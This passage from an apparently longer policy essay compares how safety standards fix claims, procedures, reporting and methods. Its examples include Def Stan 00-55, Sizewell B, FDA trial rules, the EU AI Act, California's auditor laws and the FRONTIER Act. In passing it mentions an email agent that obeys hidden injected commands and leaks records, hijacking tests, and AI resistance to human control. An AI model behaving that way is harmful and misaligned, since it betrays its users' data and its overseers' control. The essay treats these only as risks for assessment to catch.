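- **The method of evidence.** The rule can demand a particular benchmark, a red-teaming exercise or a proof.

Most of what law needs from a fixed standard comes from the claim, the procedure and the reporting, though people who ask for one often have the method in mind. Notice depends mainly on the claim. A developer who knows the claim can build towards it without knowing the exact test, but may build towards the wrong thing if given only the test. The developer also needs to know how confident the certifier has to be, which is part of the procedure.

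Equal treatment depends mainly on procedure and doesn't require identical evidence. In criminal trials, prosecutors don't have to prove every murder with fingerprints, but every defendant faces the same definition of murder, burden of proof and disclosure rules. An assessor could likewise use an internal scan on one agent and a proof on another, provided that both developers are held to the same claim and the same rule for reaching a verdict. The assessor also has to record the reasons for the verdict so that a reviewer can check them on appeal. A court deciding liability needs both the claim and the report to compare what the developer promised with what happened.

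Sometimes the rule has to fix the method too. Many countries define drink-driving as driving with more than a set amount of alcohol in the breath or blood, so the law also has to specify how the police measure it. Any AI threshold that is really a test score needs a fixed test for the same reason. As CAISI's hijacking tests showed, a limit on successful attacks means little until the rule fixes the number of attempts and the kinds of attack. A limit on the rate of leaks in real use doesn't need a fixed method, because assessors can estimate that rate in several ways.

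Buyers who want to compare products also need a common test. A regulator may have good reason to require a particular method if it is clearly better than the alternatives and developers would otherwise submit something weaker. But in each of these cases the regulator can still ask for other evidence.

### Standards that demand different kinds of evidence

Some safety standards have required more than one method. In the 1990s the British Ministry of Defence applied Defence Standard 00-55 to safety-related software in military equipment. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite it as a standard with two argument legs, one using logical proof and the other using statistical analysis to support a claim about the probability of failure.

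A proof can support the claim that the software is free of a whole class of faults, though a single failure caused by such a fault would refute that claim. Testing supports only an upper limit on the failure rate, but it also guards against a wrong specification, because testers can judge the results against the engineers' actual requirements.

British nuclear regulators took a similar approach to Sizewell B, a power station in Suffolk that opened in 1995. Its primary protection system used software to shut the reactor down if something went wrong, and it was difficult to decide how low a probability of failure the operator could claim. A "special case" procedure in the regulators' Safety Assessment Principles became the basis for a two-legged argument. The first leg concerned the quality of the development process. In the second, assessors evaluated the finished software directly, using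 evidence such as tests and static analysis (examining code without running it). The procedure fixed the kinds of evidence but did not provide a formula for the verdict, since both legs involved expert judgement.

An AI standard could borrow this structure. For the email agent, it could require one argument about how the developer trained and monitored the model and another, made by outsiders, about the finished agent. But the standard would have to specify how the arguments must differ. Bloomfield and Littlewood found no agreement on how to build multi-legged arguments, and in some, the legs used exactly the same evidence and differed only in who analysed it. If a rule required only "two independent arguments", a developer could satisfy it by hiring two teams to read the same benchmark scores. A better rule would require the developer to list each argument's assumptions and show that, if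 any one of them were false, at least one argument would still hold.

Such evidence can be expensive. Bloomfield and Littlewood report that safety assurance for a Paris RER railway system with only about 20,000 lines of code took 100 person-years. AI-written proofs would probably make the same work much cheaper today, but a regulator would still need a good reason to require it for a low-risk agent, such as one that sorts newsletters.

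In 2004 the Ministry of Defence merged its software standard into a general one, Defence Standard 00-56, which set goals and left contractors to argue that they had met them. About ten years later it brought back a separate standard for software, so neither arrangement seems to have fully satisfied it.

### How many trials a drug needs

Drug approval is the best-known case in which the law fixes the kind of evidence required. Since 1962, American companies have had to show that a new drug works through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations list acceptable comparisons, which include a placebo, another dose, another treatment and, in some cases, records of earlier patients. Companies have some choice of design, but they can't replace controlled studies with a persuasive account of how the drug works. They therefore know what kind of evidence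 to submit, even if philosophers dispute whether trials always deserve the highest rank.

The FDA long read the plural "investigations" as requiring at least two pivotal trials, the trials on which an application mainly relies. Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial and, if the errors are independent, a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing beneficial in two. However, two trials with the same design can agree because they share a flaw, such as measuring the wrong outcome. The FDA's own 1998 guidance warned that exact repetition can leave a conclusion exposed to any bias in the shared design.

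The FDA now asks for one pivotal trial by default, together with "confirmatory evidence". Its leaders, Vinay Prasad and Marty Makary, announced the change in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in February 2026. The change built on existing practice. Congress explicitly allowed approval on one trial with confirmatory evidence in 1997, and Nicholas Downing and colleagues found in 2014 that 37% of the uses approved for new drugs between 2005 and 2012 relied on a single pivotal trial. The FDA can still ask for a second trial if the first leaves too much doubt.

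Confirmatory evidence can include laboratory findings about the drug's mechanism, results in a related disease or data from ordinary medical practice. The new default replaces a repeated method with a mixture of methods, which pluralists might welcome, but it doesn't fix how much confirmatory evidence is required. To protect against chance as well as a second trial does, that evidence would have to screen out 39 of every 40 useless drugs that pass the trial by luck. This is much harder to verify for a laboratory finding than for a trial.

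AI regulators can't simply copy the FDA. Doctors have learned over decades which trial designs mislead them, and a drug's molecule stays the same after approval. AI assessors have no method with a comparable record, so a regulator who chose one pivotal test for AI now would be guessing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is notoriously difficult to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, and finds little agreement about the key risks.

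### What European rules fix

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and imposes its most detailed duties on "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and parts of law enforcement. These duties usually wouldn't apply to an ordinary email agent, but they might if the company used it to filter job applications. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand, and the Act gives no numbers for these thresholds.

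Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. If the Commission accepts the result, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. Authorities then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Developers may still use another method, but they must show that it satisfies the law.

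This presumption of conformity gives small developers a clear route to compliance without forbidding better methods, and authorities can still act if a system that follows the standard proves dangerous. But it only works if the standards are available. The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and the EU has since moved most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is August 2028. Had the duties taken effect before the standards were ready, developers would have had only a vague idea of how to meet them.

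Most high-risk systems won't receive a certificate in the ISO/IEC sense, because their developers will assess them and declare that they comply. For some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, the developer needs an independent assessor unless it has applied the harmonised standards. Certificates from these assessors last at most four or five years, depending on the product, and a substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

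General-purpose models have separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models have to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign, explains how to do this. It gives examples of suitable evaluation methods:

- sets of questions and answers, benchmarks and longer tasks
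- red-teaming and other adversarial testing
- studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous
- simulations, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault
- substitute tests where the real material is classified

Most of these are behavioural. The code also calls for open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a developer can't comply by running only a fixed benchmark. Signatories normally have to bring in independent evaluators too, with some exceptions, such as for companies that search for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

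The code fixes much of the procedure and reporting, and signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. But they define their own risk tiers and justify which tier is acceptable. Two companies could therefore run equally rigorous evaluations, get the same results and make different release decisions without either breaking the code. Signing gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but not the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would provide. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, so it may soon have to decide how much variation between companies to tolerate.

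### Certifying the management

A company can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers an organisation's "AI management system", the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which it develops or uses AI. An independent certifier checks, for example, that the organisation assesses risks, assigns people to deal with them and reviews whether its measures work.

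The certificate does not measure how often a particular model leaks records. The developer of the email agent could earn one honestly, follow all its own procedures and still sell an agent that obeys most hidden commands, if its managers had decided to accept that risk. Certifying management is still worthwhile, because a developer with good procedures is more likely to notice the problem after an update. It also gives assessors evidence about the development process, as the first leg did at Sizewell B. But buyers may mistakenly read "certified to an AI standard" as a claim about the agent.

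Some newer schemes combine the two kinds of evidence. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes one that pairs an examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Desai runs an assessment firm and has a commercial interest in this market, but the combination makes sense for an agent whose underlying model changes several times a year.

### California's verifiers

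California has gone further than most American states in regulating AI auditors. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of "independent verification organisations", which must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks.

SB 813 leaves the method almost entirely open. Applicants must tell the state which "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" they propose to use, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). They can accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire an assessor.

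AB 1405 sets firmer rules for audit reports. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), each report must cover the audit's scope, results, supporting documents and limitations, and any corrective measures needed. Auditors must keep the records for at least ten years. These rules would help a court reconstruct what an auditor knew. But the audits check the controls a developer needs to comply with state law, and the state's Legislative Analyst's Office describes California's existing duties for frontier developers as largely about public reporting. An auditor can therefore confirm that a developer complied with the law without finding that its model is safe.

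The history of SB 813 shows how closely legal protection depends on what a standard specifies. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described the original idea as a trade in which companies that prove they follow safety standards get some immunity from lawsuits. Under an early version of the bill (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), private bodies would have certified models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, would have had a state commission write a "minimum compliance" standard and a more demanding "advanced safety" standard. Legislators removed the commission and both standards in August 2026. Under the final law, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

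The weaker protection seems right, because a presumption of reasonable care would have been hard to defend when each verifier could choose its own methods and the state had set no threshold. But even the final wording leaves a gap. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, complained that the bill gave legal weight to "identified" standards without specifying who identifies them or how a court should decide which one applies. It also feared that companies would feel forced to buy unnecessary audits. The Alliance opposed the whole bill and represents companies that would face the audits, but its complaint that companies lack notice of which standard applies is fair.

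Newsom also asked four outside experts to advise on stronger rules. The resulting report, released on November 18, recommends that the state set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow, and that independent testing continue through training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed verifiers would turn these standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts' report also suggests that the state consider assigning verifiers to developers, and that companies report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

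This division of labour suits the law better than SB 813 does. Elected officials would answer for the claim, experts would choose and improve the tests, and assigning verifiers would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient one. A lot depends on how precisely the state words its baseline, because if it asks only for "reasonable" safety, each verifier will have to invent a threshold. The report is not binding, but Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office.

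The same report shows why appeals need a fixed claim. It proposes letting officials shut down a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order, and a judge would have to decide within days whether the evidence was compelling, probably with experts on both sides. Agreed definitions and a complete testing record would make that decision much easier.

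Illinois now requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and Virginia has asked a commission to study how to license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

At the federal level, the White House accord of September 29, 2026 specifies much less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

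The outside auditor is supposed to judge whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so a developer with modest aims could pass more easily than an ambitious one. The National Law Review notes that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no test methods and no requirement to publish the results. Desai points out that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour.

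The accord still has some value. Boards will find it harder to claim ignorance if an auditor has warned them, and the companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But a customer can't compare two companies' audits, and because no rule requires the auditors' verdicts, nobody can appeal against them.

On July 23, 2026, Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, Democrat Lori Trahan and other sponsors introduced a more demanding proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in the House of Representatives. It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach, praises the bill for setting one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", while letting licensed verifiers compete to improve their methods. The government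 could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate in practice. OpenAI supports the audit requirement, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Revoking licences would work well for common failures, which would soon expose a careless verifier, but badly for the catastrophes the bill is about. If a verifier approved ten models that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, it would still have a 99% chance of a clean record after the first year. Developers would meanwhile have a reason to prefer verifiers who approve quickly. The government would therefore need to check verifiers directly, for instance by sending them models with planted faults.

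Congress hasn't passed the bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is unclear what form their AI legislation will take.

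The table compares these rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Claim and threshold | Procedure | Reporting | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | General duties; developer sets the numbers | Mostly fixed | Fixed | Open; harmonised standards give a presumption |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Developer sets the risk tiers | Mostly fixed | Fixed | Examples, plus open-ended testing |
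| ISO/IEC 42001 | Concerns management | Fixed | Partly fixed | Open |
| California's 2026 laws | Compliance with state law | Rules for auditors | Fixed contents | Verifier proposes |
| California's November report | State would set a baseline | Licensed verifiers | Full findings go to the state | Verifiers write the tests |
| White House accord | Controls work "as intended" | Four layers, few details | To a board committee | Open |
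| FRONTIER Act (bill) | "Adequate" mitigation | Licensed verifiers | Model and incident reports | Open |

None of them sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Legislators have mostly avoided prescribing a method, which is sensible while the methods are weak, but they have also avoided setting a threshold. Developers and auditors therefore choose the threshold themselves, although it affects everyone, and often nobody outside the company can challenge their choice.

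### Minimal compliance and outdated rules

Critics of fixed rules have good evidence that people do the minimum. Volkswagen's test-recognising software was fraud, but honest companies also build to the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, started crashing cars into a barrier at the front corner on the driver's side. Manufacturers strengthened their cars to do well. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating. The manufacturers had broken no rule and drivers were safer, but many passengers had not benefited equally.

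The institute responded by adding a passenger-side rating. An AI regulator could do the same whenever assessors found a gap, but it would have to act much more often. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, argues that AI laws become outdated almost immediately, even when legislators pass them quickly.

Legal procedure can make this worse. California's air regulator plans to make companies calculate some of their greenhouse gas emissions using guidance from 2015, which is being revised. Mondaq's *SB 253's 2027 Rules Take Shape* (2026) explains that under the state's administrative law, a rule cannot automatically adopt future changes to an outside standard. An AI rule that named the current edition of a benchmark could have the same problem, and developers might have trained their models on the questions long before the state could replace them. The regulator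 is more flexible about the outside checks on companies' figures, and would accept any of several recognised assurance standards.

These are strong reasons to keep particular tests out of legislation, but much weaker reasons to leave out the claim itself. A limit on how often customer records may leak will probably make sense for many years, whatever model the agent uses. SB 813 partly addresses the problem by requiring the state to review its criteria for verifiers regularly. Each revision should come with a transition period, or developers will lose the notice the standard was meant to provide.

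### Rules nobody can enforce

Open-ended rules can fail just as badly. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, with plenty of freedom to choose their evidence. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that they had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, yet the people responsible for checking the safety case had accepted it. Even a crude rule against signing off a safety case while serious hazards remain open would have forced someone to reexamine it.

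A similar rule would suit AI. The law could require developers to answer every doubt on a published list before an email agent is certified, but let them choose how to answer each one. The list would give an appeal panel something definite to check. Assessors could also add their own doubts, which would give developers less reason to do only the minimum.

A numerical threshold doesn't always make a rule enforceable, because compliance may be impossible to demonstrate. Aviation regulators can't measure whether software meets their limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, so they instead accept compliance with a fixed procedure set out in a document called DO-178C. For the most critical software, it sets 71 objectives, such as tests that trace back to every requirement, and someone other than the developer has to verify 30 of them.

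This approach has worked well in aviation, though engineers still can't prove that meeting the objectives achieves the required failure rate. AI regulators may have to do something similar for harms such as resistance to human control. If they do, the certificate should state that the developer completed the required procedure and leave out any unproven figure for the remaining risk.
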